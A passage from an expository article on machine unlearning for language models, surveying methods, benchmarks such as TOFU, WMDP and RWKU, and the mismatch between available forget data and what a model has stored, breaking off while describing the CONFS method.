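# When the data available for machine unlearning does not match what the model has stored

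## How unlearning works and what it asks of the forget data

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the research to privacy law, specifically Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A company can delete a row from a database, but a large language model has no such row because training spreads the effect of each document over billions of numerical parameters. Developers have since become interested in using unlearning to remove copyrighted books and knowledge that might help someone build a weapon.

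Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data is the obvious remedy, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. Liu adds that someone must first find the data, which for a popular subject like Harry Potter means searching a trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) for every reference.

Suppose a retired schoolteacher discovers that a chatbot can tell strangers facts about her, and she asks the company that runs it to remove them from the model. She can write down many facts about her life, but she cannot see which of them the model has stored, in what wording, or whether it has stored others she would not think to list. The company's staff have to turn what she writes into training examples, and they cannot see what the model has stored much better than she can.

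### The objective

Researchers describe the task with two sets of examples and a yardstick. The forget set contains examples of what the target model, the one under repair, should lose. The retain set contains examples of knowledge or behavior that should survive. The yardstick is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the aim as

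$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is the distribution of outputs from the retrained reference, $p_u$ is that of the unlearned model, and $D$ is some measure of the distance between them. For a large commercial model nobody has $p^*$. Most methods therefore fine-tune the target model, that is, train it a little further, on a substitute objective:

$$L = L_f + \lambda L_r$$

The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss $L_r$ stays low while the model still does well on the retain set. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

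*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the forget set as a subset of the training data, and the comparison with a retrained reference makes sense only under that definition. The substitute objective doesn't enforce it. An engineer can put any text into $L_f$, including text the target model never saw, and the optimizer will still run.

### The main methods

Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of forget loss. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the prediction loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set $D_f$, or, equivalently, minimizes

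$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Each update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L_{GA}$, with $\eta$ the step size, so every step makes the forget examples less probable. Because the logarithm in the loss has no lower bound, the optimizer can keep reducing the loss indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues show in a small classifier that the gradient on an example keeps a constant size even after the model has unlearned it, so the parameters keep moving at a steady speed. In language models, this leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the output turns to gibberish and general ability drops toward zero. When they used the method to remove 1% of a set of biographies, their measure of forgetting peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply.

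Gradient difference adds a counterweight. In the notation of Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, with $L(S, w)$ for the average prediction loss of a model with parameters $w$ on a set $S$, the objective is

$$L_{diff} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

where $S_F$ is the forget set and $S_R$ the retain set. For every forget example the procedure also draws a retain example at random and trains on it in the normal direction. A common variant replaces the second term with a penalty on any drift between the model's old and new predictions on the retain set, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

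Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. Developers often tune a chatbot on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected; Zhang and colleagues keep only the rejected half and treat each forget example as an answer to avoid. Their loss is

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

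where $\pi_{ref}$ is the target model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical and $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ is about 0.18 once training has cut an answer's probability to a tenth of its original value. It then shrinks toward zero, so an example's push on the parameters weakens as the model unlearns it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters' distance from their initial values grows logarithmically with the number of steps, whereas under gradient ascent it grows linearly.

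The weight measures how far the model has moved from its own starting point, so it doesn't measure whether the model had stored the fact to begin with. If the schoolteacher's list includes a job the model never learned about, that example starts with a weight of 1, the same as a fact the model can recite.

Comparisons often include two later methods, SimNPO and UNDIAL. SimNPO drops the reference model from the NPO loss and divides the answer's log-probability by its length, so that long and short answers count equally. UNDIAL takes the original model's predictions, lowers the score of the token to be forgotten, and trains the model to match the adjusted predictions, which gives training a fixed endpoint.

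Rejection tuning teaches the model to decline. Maini and colleagues pair each question in the forget set with one of about a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" and minimize

$$L_{idk} = L(S_R, w) + L(S_F^{idk}, w)$$

where $S_F^{idk}$ is the forget set with its answers replaced. This method needs the questions and can do without the true answers. The company could train on "Where did she teach?" without writing down the school, although somebody still has to think of the question.

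Other methods act on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, first proposed one called CUT, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has in its place representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

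$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\left\|h(x_F) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\left\|h(x_R) - h_0(x_R)\right\|^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the text $x$, and $h_0$ is the same quantity in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a random direction fixed in advance, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ weighs the second term. The first term pushes the hidden states of forget texts $x_F$ toward one meaningless point, while the second keeps those of retain texts $x_R$ close to their original values. Dang and colleagues argue that the first term lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates, making them wrong or nonsensical. RMU does not need questions and answers. Its forget texts serve as samples of a subject, and Li and colleagues say they want methods that can unlearn a whole distribution of knowledge from limited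 samples.

Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and rejection tuning and RMU as attempts to suppress its expression. They add that, according to recent findings, many of the methods intended to remove knowledge may also work by suppressing its expression.

### How researchers score the result

Token probability is the most direct score. Maini and colleagues take the probability of the correct answer $a$ given the question $q$ and adjust it for length, $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A low value on the forget set suggests forgetting, but only for that wording of the answer.

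ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the model's output and a reference answer share in the same order, gaps allowed. Its recall version divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. If the reference is "She taught chemistry in Leeds" and the model writes "She taught physics in Leeds", four of five words match and the score is 0.8, even though the key fact is missing. ROUGE-L can also disagree with the probability score. A model's top answer may become wrong while the correct one keeps nearly all its probability, which Maini and colleagues call an illusion of forgetting.

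The truth ratio is meant to avoid dependence on an answer's exact wording. It divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the true one. The ratios are computed for every forget question in both the unlearned model and a retrained reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is called "forget quality", and when it is above 0.05, the test cannot tell the two models apart.

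Multiple-choice accuracy is cruder and easier to compare between models. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so unlearning counts as successful if accuracy falls to about that level. Utility is performance on everything the model should retain, and each benchmark measures it differently. Maini and colleagues combine nine scores from three sets of questions by their harmonic mean, which is low if any score is near zero.

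### Where the benchmarks' forget data come from

To build the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They then fine-tuned open models on all 4,000 pairs, which raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set contains the pairs for 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set contains the rest. Producing a retrained reference takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the retain set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

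TOFU is built so that the forget data match what the model has stored. Each fact appeared in only one place in training, in the same words as the forget set, and the model learned nothing about these fictitious authors from any other source. Still, none of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 when removing 1% of the data, although NPO with a retain loss later reached that level when removing 10%. Unlearning can evidently fail for reasons other than bad forget data.

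*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses two forget sets of real text, BBC news articles collected after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. The corresponding retain sets are other news articles and pages from a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia. *MUSE* tests verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and scoring its continuation with ROUGE. It tests knowledge with questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text, and measures utility with the same question score on the retain set. As in TOFU, the researchers have the exact text the model learned from and can compare the result with a retrained reference.

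WMDP lacks that certainty. It covers hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry that could not responsibly be published, so experts wrote multiple-choice questions on precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous material (3,668 questions in the conference version). The biology forget set is a collection of papers from the PubMed database that the question writers had drawn on, and the computer security forget set is a filtered crawl of documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists about 24,500 entries for biology and 1,000 for computer security. The retain set is Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses the same combination.

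It is unknown whether a given target model ever trained on those papers. The method uses the forget set as a proxy for a subject and the questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues nonetheless report large effects. CUT took the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within that average, accuracy on ordinary virology and computer security fell heavily, an example of collateral suppression, the loss of knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

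*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest by supplying neither a forget set nor a retain set, on the ground that a real operator would often have neither. Its targets are 200 famous people, and a method receives the target model and a name, such as Stephen King. As a workaround, Jin and colleagues prompt the target model to write about the person and train on what it produces. For testing, they had GPT-4 draft questions from Wikipedia pages and kept the 13,131 that LLaMA3 8B could answer. A further 11,379 questions cover neighboring knowledge. After unlearning King, a model should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but should still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

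The schoolteacher resembles the fictitious authors in TOFU, whom Maini and colleagues designed to mimic a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They expect such people, rather than celebrities, to exercise the right to be forgotten. But her letter is not a copy of the training data. It may leave out facts that the model has stored (omitted facts), and it may list facts that the model never had (never-learned facts). Even when a fact appears in both, the wording may differ. She writes "I taught at a school in Leeds", while the model may have learned this from a match report, a retirement notice and a former pupil's blog. Any such difference between the forget set and what the target model has stored is forget-set misalignment. Liu gives the example of "Biden is the US president", which occurs in countless forms, so even perfectly unlearning the examples in a request would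 not be enough. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning in the real world requires first finding a forget set and then running an effective method on it, and that TOFU tests only the second step.

### Test questions as the definition of the target

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that when the forget data are vague, the test questions end up determining what counts as forgotten. They distinguish benchmarks by how closely they specify the data: TOFU names examples known to be in the training set, WMDP supplies examples that may or may not have been in it, and RWKU gives a topic with no data. The less a benchmark specifies, the more "forgetting" comes to mean failing its questions. The problem is widespread, since 82% of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they surveyed judge success by separate forget and retain questions, and 31% use TOFU or WMDP.

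Their evidence is a series of methods that pass the tests without solving the problem. For TOFU, they built a filter that searches each question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and prints a refusal if it finds one. It blocked at least 99.7% of forget questions and let every retain question through, without changing the model. On WMDP, they examined ECO, a published method that trains a classifier to spot forget questions and ignores the forget set that the benchmark supplies. The classifier relied on a line that the testing software adds above each question, in which the word "college" identified the harmless ones. Without that line, its accuracy was 37%, worse than chance.

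The same paper also tested questions that mixed forgotten and retained material, replacing a wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's biology papers. In college biology, the original model's accuracy fell by 2% and the RMU model's by 20%. This suggests that the disruption RMU causes is tied at least partly to the forget set's vocabulary. If a teacher shares her surname with a town, unlearning one might therefore disrupt the model's answers about the other.

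Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks specify the data to unlearn, preferably data added by fine-tuning as in TOFU, and that researchers use the words "censorship" or "alignment" for suppressing a general topic. This would make results easier to trust. It would also make the schoolteacher's request a marginal case for unlearning research, because although her facts came from particular training documents, neither she nor the company can identify them. Testing whether the model has forgotten her facts is hard for the same reason as training it to forget them, since whoever writes the questions has to guess what the model has stored. Jin and colleagues reduce the guesswork by keeping only questions that a model answers correctly, which excludes facts that model never learned but cannot reveal a stored fact that nobody thought to ask about.

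## Why obtainable data differ from what a model stores

To find out what the model might have stored about the schoolteacher, the company could go back to the training text, but sometimes the law forbids it to keep that text or someone else controls access. Even a complete copy would be of limited help, because many documents can contribute to a single sentence that the model produces, and the model may not have retained a document just because it was in the training data.

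### Limits on obtaining the data

People can request erasure of their personal data under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation on any of several grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, but they cannot inspect a training corpus. Article 15 lets them ask for a copy of the personal data an organization is processing, but to answer a request from a schoolteacher, for example, the company would have to find her data among trillions of tokens. A search for her name would return text about other people who share it, and would miss a blog post that refers to her only as "our old chemistry teacher".

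People who assemble a corpus on hazardous topics may restrict who sees it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, handles requests for WMDP's biology forget set through an online form. Applicants give their name and institution, list every collaborator who may have access, and agree not to pass the papers to anyone else without permission. The papers are still easy to get, since SecureBio expects to send them within 24 hours and Hugging Face also lists the corpus. But they only cover topics close to the dangerous material. The benchmark's designers chose not to publish the most dangerous details, so almost nobody working to remove those details from models can check whether a forget set covers them.

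Some material is illegal to possess. Section 2252A of Title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse images, so an engineer who wants an image generator to lose the ability to produce them ordinarily cannot start by collecting examples. Similar laws can apply to text. Section 58 of the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to possess, without a reasonable excuse, a document containing information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism.

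A copyright settlement can require a developer to destroy text it already has. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by authors over pirated books, requires Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to destroy every file it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies that originate from those files. Anthropic has thirty days from final judgment to do this and must certify the destruction in writing. It may keep scanned copies of the same works, and it need not destroy files that a court order or another law requires it to preserve. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on July 20, covers 482,460 listed works. The court held that one objector's request to delete AI models was beyond the scope of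 the settlement.

Anthropic states in the agreement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of its commercial models. The case therefore doesn't show that any public model holds books whose source files are gone, but a developer that had trained on such files could end up with such a model. The agreement also leaves authors free to sue over what a model outputs, so a developer might have to suppress a book after destroying its copy. It could buy another copy, but that would lack the reviews, quotations and fan pages from which the model may also have learned the book's text.

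### The corpus footprint

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) measures how widely such text spreads. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts. It tests curators, the procedures that turn a removal request into a forget set. The paper defines a work's corpus footprint as all the passages in a training corpus that may help a model reproduce it.

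Their measure of the footprint is coverage, the share of a work's words that lie inside an exact match with the corpus. For a work $w$ of $m$ words and a minimum match length of $N$ words,

$$\mathrm{cov}_{\geq N}(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{word } j \text{ lies in a match of at least } N \text{ words}\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take a ten-word line whose first seven words appear together somewhere in the corpus, while the last three appear in no match. Its coverage is 70% at $N = 5$ and zero at $N = 8$.

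Jha and colleagues searched a mix of text prepared for a late stage of training the open Olmo 3 models. Matches of five or more words cover 94.2% of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", and matches of 25 or more words cover 56.4%. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Some of the lyrics were in places that someone looking for them would be unlikely to check, including a Python file on GitHub, a *Baltimore Sun* report on a flash mob, a programmer's answer that uses the lines as filler text, and a food review that uses the chorus to describe a sandwich. Matches are common across the benchmark, where 98.6% of works have at least one five-word match in the same corpus and the median work has matches in 119 documents.

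Five ordinary words in a row can turn up by chance, so the 94.2% figure probably includes phrases unrelated to the song. The figure for 25 words is much harder to attribute to chance. But a changed capital letter or line break prevents an exact match, and the search misses paraphrases and translations. Jha and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as a lower bound on the overlap that a curator would miss by looking only for official copies.

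A footprint can form within weeks of a work's release. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on December 31, 2024, and the January 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, already contained its full lyrics, with some passages of 50 words appearing more than 10,000 times. Part of a footprint can also be older than the work. "Red Terror", by The Weeknd, came out after the Olmo corpus was complete, yet about 20% of its words appear there in matching passages of seven words or more, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If The Weeknd's publisher asked a developer to remove the song, a curator searching for its words would find the poem, which the publisher doesn't own and other people may want the model to keep.

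Sometimes there may be no source document to find. Another song by The Weeknd, "Drive", came out in 2025 and is newer than the training data of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-32B, two of the models that Jha and colleagues tested. Both models still gave high probability to parts of its chorus, which is so repetitive that a model can continue it from the lines in the prompt.

### What remains after removing exact copies

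A long match between a document and a model's output may not be good evidence that the model learned the words from that document. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing the matching text from the training data and training again from scratch.

The researchers first trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced exactly the next 25 when it always chose the most probable token. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 of these 50-token passages. The researchers then deleted those passages from the training data with filters of different strength. The weakest filter removed only exact copies of a full passage, and the strongest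 removed any 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with any passage. After each filtering, they trained a new model on the remaining data.

When only exact copies were removed, the new models still completed as many as 40% of the passages word for word. The five-token filter reduced this to about 1%. Liu and colleagues took a random selection of the passages the models could still complete, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. One passage came from a genealogy site that repeats a sentence about its community maintaining a surname's family history, changing only the surname. After the version for "Mienert-barth" is deleted, the model can still learn the sentence from the other versions and copy the surname from the prompt. The few passages that models could still complete after the strongest filter were mostly patterns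 they can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

The stronger, five-token filter also removed about 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for removing exact copies. A request about one song would remove far less than a request about 151,598 passages, but it would face the same problem. A search broad enough to catch near-duplicates also catches unrelated text that shares a common phrase, and narrowing the search to spare that text means missing near-duplicates.

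These models were small by current standards, and the passages they could recite tended to be text that websites reproduce from a template. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) sampled text that another small model, OLMo-2-1B, could recite, and likewise reports many software licenses and other boilerplate. A novel has fewer near-duplicates than a software license, so the 40% figure may not apply to novels. Facts are likely harder than either, since people seldom repeat a fact in the same words.

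A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a model can evidently assemble a text from many imperfect copies, none of which contains it. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, and in others they changed the case of letters. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief training on the copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a target text verbatim when half the tokens in each copy were random. The researchers designed these copies to evade a search, and ordinary web pages don't look like them, but misspelled transcripts and partial quotations are milder versions of the same thing.

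The first experiment also raises a problem with judging unlearning against a model retrained without the deleted data. Each of Liu and colleagues' filtered models is such a reference, so an unlearning method that matched one perfectly would count as a complete success, even though the resulting model would still recite up to 40% of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a given text. Whether the reference model can recite a song depends on which documents somebody chose to leave out of its training data.

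### How a model stores a fact

A neural network does not store each fact in a fixed location. Each training step slightly adjusts all the parameters to reduce the prediction loss on a batch of text. A match report, a retirement notice and a former pupil's blog may each strengthen the model's association between the schoolteacher and Leeds, while millions of unrelated documents change the same parameters. What the model learns from one document also depends on how earlier documents have changed those parameters. As a result, nobody can simply subtract the blog's contribution after training.

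When someone asks a question, its wording determines the hidden states, and the parameters act on those states to produce an answer. "Where did she teach?" and "Which chemistry teachers worked at that school?" call for the same fact, but the model may arrive at it through partly different computations. A short calculation shows what this means for a forget set. Suppose the company takes one small step of gradient ascent on a forget example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$. To a first approximation, the effect on a different prompt $x'$ with answer $y'$ is

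$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x') \approx -\eta\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y'|x') \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, as before. The dot product measures how far the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. If it is large and positive, the second answer becomes less probable along with the first. If it is close to zero, the second answer hardly changes, even when a human reader would say that both express the same fact. The formula applies equally to facts that nobody asked to remove, so a forget example can damage an unrelated answer that happens to rely on the same parameters while leaving a paraphrase of its own content almost untouched.

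A model may also be able to infer a fact that its developers have removed. If it no longer links the schoolteacher with Leeds but still stores the name of her school and where the school is, it can combine those two facts to recover the link.

### Four kinds of gap

Forget-set misalignment takes four forms.

An omission is a stored fact missing from the forget set. The schoolteacher might not mention a car accident that a local newspaper covered thirty years ago, because she has forgotten the article or never knew it was online.

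Excess is the reverse problem, in which the forget set contains material that the model never stored. Jha and colleagues divided song lyrics into overlapping 200-character stretches, gave a model the first half of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the exact second half. They counted a stretch as extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand. They then drew up a removal request for 50 songs that Llama-3.1-8B could partly recite. Only 599 of the 8,513 stretches in those songs (about 7%) were extractable. A forget set made from the complete lyrics would therefore consist mostly of passages that the model was very unlikely to recite. Some of these may still have left weaker traces, since a probability below the threshold doesn't prove that the model learned nothing. Extractable passages also differ between models, so a forget set that fits Llama-3.1-8B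 may not fit another model given the same request.

The forget set and the model can hold the same fact in different wordings or for different tasks. TOFU's forget set gives each fact about an author as one question with one answer, but a user may ask for it in another way. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *From Domains to Instances* that a model can still answer paraphrased questions after unlearning on such pairs.

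A difference of scope means that the forget set covers a wider or narrower subject than the request. For example, a songwriter may want a model to stop reciting a song but not mind if the model can still name the artist who recorded it. If the curator collects reviews and encyclopedia articles along with the lyrics, the forget set will include facts that the model has stored but that nobody asked to have removed.

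Fixing one mismatch between the forget set and what the model has stored can create another. To avoid omissions, the company can add every page that mentions the schoolteacher, but those pages will also describe her colleagues and the school's football results. If it instead limits the forget set to facts the model reproduces when questioned, it will omit any stored fact that its questions fail to elicit.

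### The real and the ideal forget set

Xu and colleagues make the difference of form precise by distinguishing a real forget set from an ideal one. The real set contains only text that is in the training corpus $D$. Its contents depend on the kind of request. For a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, it consists of every text in $D$ that belongs to that subject. For a single statement $q$, such as "Ron is 16 years old", it consists of the exact occurrences of that statement:

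$$D_f^{real} = \{x \in D \mid x = q\}$$

The ideal set adds statements that carry the same information but are absent from the corpus:

$$D_f^{ideal} = D_f^{real} \cup \{x' \notin D \mid \exists x \in D_f^{real},\; x' \sim x\}$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that two texts are equivalent in meaning. Xu and colleagues count paraphrases and logical consequences as equivalent, so the ideal set includes "Ron is sixteen" even if nobody ever wrote it. No one could list the whole set. Xu and colleagues present it as a description of what unlearning should cover, to be approximated with generated text.

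Taken literally, the definition for single statements excludes paraphrases that appear in the corpus. Suppose the request is to unlearn "Ron is 16 years old", and the corpus contains both that sentence and "Ron, aged sixteen". The second sentence isn't in the real set because it isn't identical to the request, and it isn't one of the additions because it is already in the corpus. The problem is worse in the schoolteacher's case, because if no training document contains her exact words, both the real set and the ideal set are empty. Xu and colleagues clearly intend something broader, since they write that unlearning should target the underlying information. Their practical procedure avoids the problem by starting from the requested statement and adding paraphrases of it, whether or not they appear in the corpus.

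The distinction also complicates the choice of a standard for evaluating unlearning. Xu and colleagues keep retraining without the real set as the most feasible standard, although a model retrained this way can still learn the fact from any paraphrase left in the corpus. An unlearning method that removed the whole ideal set would therefore produce a model that differs from the retrained one, and the method would score worse on a test of similarity between the two.

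Both sets also start from the corpus or the request, regardless of what the model retained. A sentence that appeared once in training and left no trace in the model belongs to the real set just as much as one the model can reproduce. Reducing this excess requires information from the model itself, which is why Xu and colleagues have the target model generate the forget examples in their method, BiForget.

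## The case for forget data drawn from the model itself

BiForget reflects a view, shared by several research groups, that the best available record of what a model has stored is the text it produces when prompted, because nobody can read its knowledge off its parameters. A company that took this view would give the model the schoolteacher's name, collect its answers, and train it to stop giving them, rather than start from her letter. If the method worked perfectly, the forget set would include the car accident that she had forgotten and leave out the job that the model never learned about.

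In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) favor drawing forget data from the model itself because outside data are often hard to get and may not match what the model has stored.

### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers tried to recover forget data from models before models could answer questions. An image classifier only takes a picture and returns a probability for each label, so they had to work backward from the probabilities. *Jellyfish* (2026) describes a line of this research called zero-shot unlearning, in which the method has neither the forget data nor the retain data. One technique creates noise patterns that maximize the classifier's loss on the unwanted class and uses them to make the classifier forget that class. It then creates other patterns that minimize the loss on the remaining classes and uses them to repair the classifier.

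Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, reconstruct recognizable pictures instead. In their example, a training set of handwritten digits contains hundreds of sevens with a crossbar, all wrongly labeled as twos, and the engineer has only a few of them. Unlearning only those few would leave hundreds that still support the mistake. So Yoon and colleagues train a second network to generate pictures that the classifier labels confidently and labels the same way after a change such as cropping. For the sevens, the pictures must also produce hidden states similar to those of the few samples. A filter selects the generated pictures that resemble the samples, and the engineer fine-tunes the classifier on them with the correct label.

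Given 3% of the mislabeled sevens, this method raised accuracy on crossed sevens from zero to 100%, and accuracy on the other digits barely moved (99.4% to 99.3%). The classifier held enough information to reconstruct the missing pictures, but only with the samples as a rough guide. When Yoon and colleagues trained the generator without the comparison to the samples or two other aids, accuracy on crossed sevens was 0.3%, and restoring the comparison alone brought it to 98.1%. Color photographs were harder to reconstruct. Removing the class "truck" with 3% of its pictures cut accuracy on trucks from 96.3% to 4.5%, but also cut accuracy on everything else from 92.7% to 86.4%.

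### Searching for good prompts

With a language model, an engineer can prompt for text instead of reconstructing data. Jin and colleagues did this for RWKU with handwritten prompts. Xie and colleagues object that fixed prompts, each used in a single pass, may capture only a narrow part of what the model has stored, so they search for better prompts automatically.

They score each candidate prompt on the relevance and diversity of the responses it produces. Relevance comes from an outside measure chosen for the task, such as a program that rates how toxic a text is. For diversity they use the Vendi score. They turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and build a matrix of the similarities between all pairs. With the matrix scaled so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, the score is

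$$v = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

This behaves like a count of distinct responses. Four identical responses give $v = 1$, and four that have nothing in common give $v = 4$. The overall score combines diversity $v$ with relevance $r$ in a weighted harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{r}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance. A prompt that yields the same insult a hundred times scores badly, and so does one that yields a hundred different harmless remarks.

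A small neural network learns to predict a prompt's score, and a search algorithm called NeuralUCB uses the predictions to choose the next prompt. Each round ends by using the best prompt to generate a batch of forget examples. The next round measures diversity against everything collected so far, which should push the search toward new material.

The prompts found by the search varied little. For toxicity, the winning instruction in the first round was to "generate a response that is toxic and insulting". In the second round "provide" replaced "generate", and in the third the instruction was to create an AI system that could generate such a response. Xie and colleagues concede that the instructions are not always ideal. Much of the variety in their 89,497 toxic examples probably came from the opening lines that the model had to continue. They took these lines from two public datasets and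 discarded the original continuations, so people still chose what the model was asked to write about.

The unlearning step works by subtraction. Xie and colleagues first train a small add-on module on the forget examples in the ordinary direction, so that the module records the parameter changes that make the model better at the unwanted behavior. They subtract those changes from the model, train another module on retain data to repair the damage, add that one, and repeat. After $t$ rounds the parameters are

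$$\Phi^{(t)} = \Phi_0 - \mu_0\,\Delta\Phi^{(0)}_{forget} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{retain} - \mu_i\,\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{forget}\right)$$

where $\Phi_0$ is the original model and each $\Delta\Phi$ is one module's changes. They choose each $\mu_i$ so that the unwanted behavior falls by at least 90% within the round, or at least falls by more than utility does. They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that utility returns to at least 95% of its level at the start of the round.

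In the toxicity experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the retain module partly reversed the reduction in toxicity from subtraction. On the most provocative prompts, the first subtraction cut the toxicity score from 0.731 to 0.342, adding the retain module raised it to 0.469, and a second subtraction lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 7.2 to 7.6 overall. An older method that subtracts a single module trained on outside data ended with a toxicity score of 0.448 and a perplexity of 10.4.

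That comparison changes the data and the procedure at once. Xie and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, subtracting one module in every case and adjusting its weight until the toxicity scores were about equal. Outside data gave a perplexity of 10.4, the model's own responses to the same opening lines gave 7.8, and its responses to opening lines from the other dataset gave 9.6. Both self-generated sets did less damage than the outside data, but the gap between them (1.8) was larger than the gap between the worse one and the outside data (0.8). The choice of opening lines therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the model wrote the responses.

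They ran a similar test on the ability to pick out people's names in a text. When both versions had forgotten the same amount, the average score on four other types of name and term was 0.280 after unlearning on self-generated data and 0.228 after unlearning on outside data. Both versions did heavy damage, since the score before unlearning was 0.464. On programming, the full method reduced the share of problems solved from 69.3% to 0.3%, while the older method with outside data reduced it to 1.9%. Both lowered mathematical ability from 74% to about 65%.

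All three targets are habits or skills, and any typical sample of a skill may be enough to suppress it. The schoolteacher's request is different because each fact about her is separate, so unlearning a sample of them leaves the rest in place.

### Turning answers into separate facts

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CONFS, a method for requests like hers. It counts a claim as memorized if the model gives it consistently across repeated answers, even if the claim is false. If the model always gives the wrong school, CONFS treats that school as something to remove, because the model will otherwise continue to output it to users.

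CONFS starts with a step called confession, which prompts the target model for everything it can recall about a person, given only the name. It does this five times, with some randomness in the choice of words. In an example about Donald Trump's education, one of the resulting claims is that he studied at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and has a B.S. in economics.

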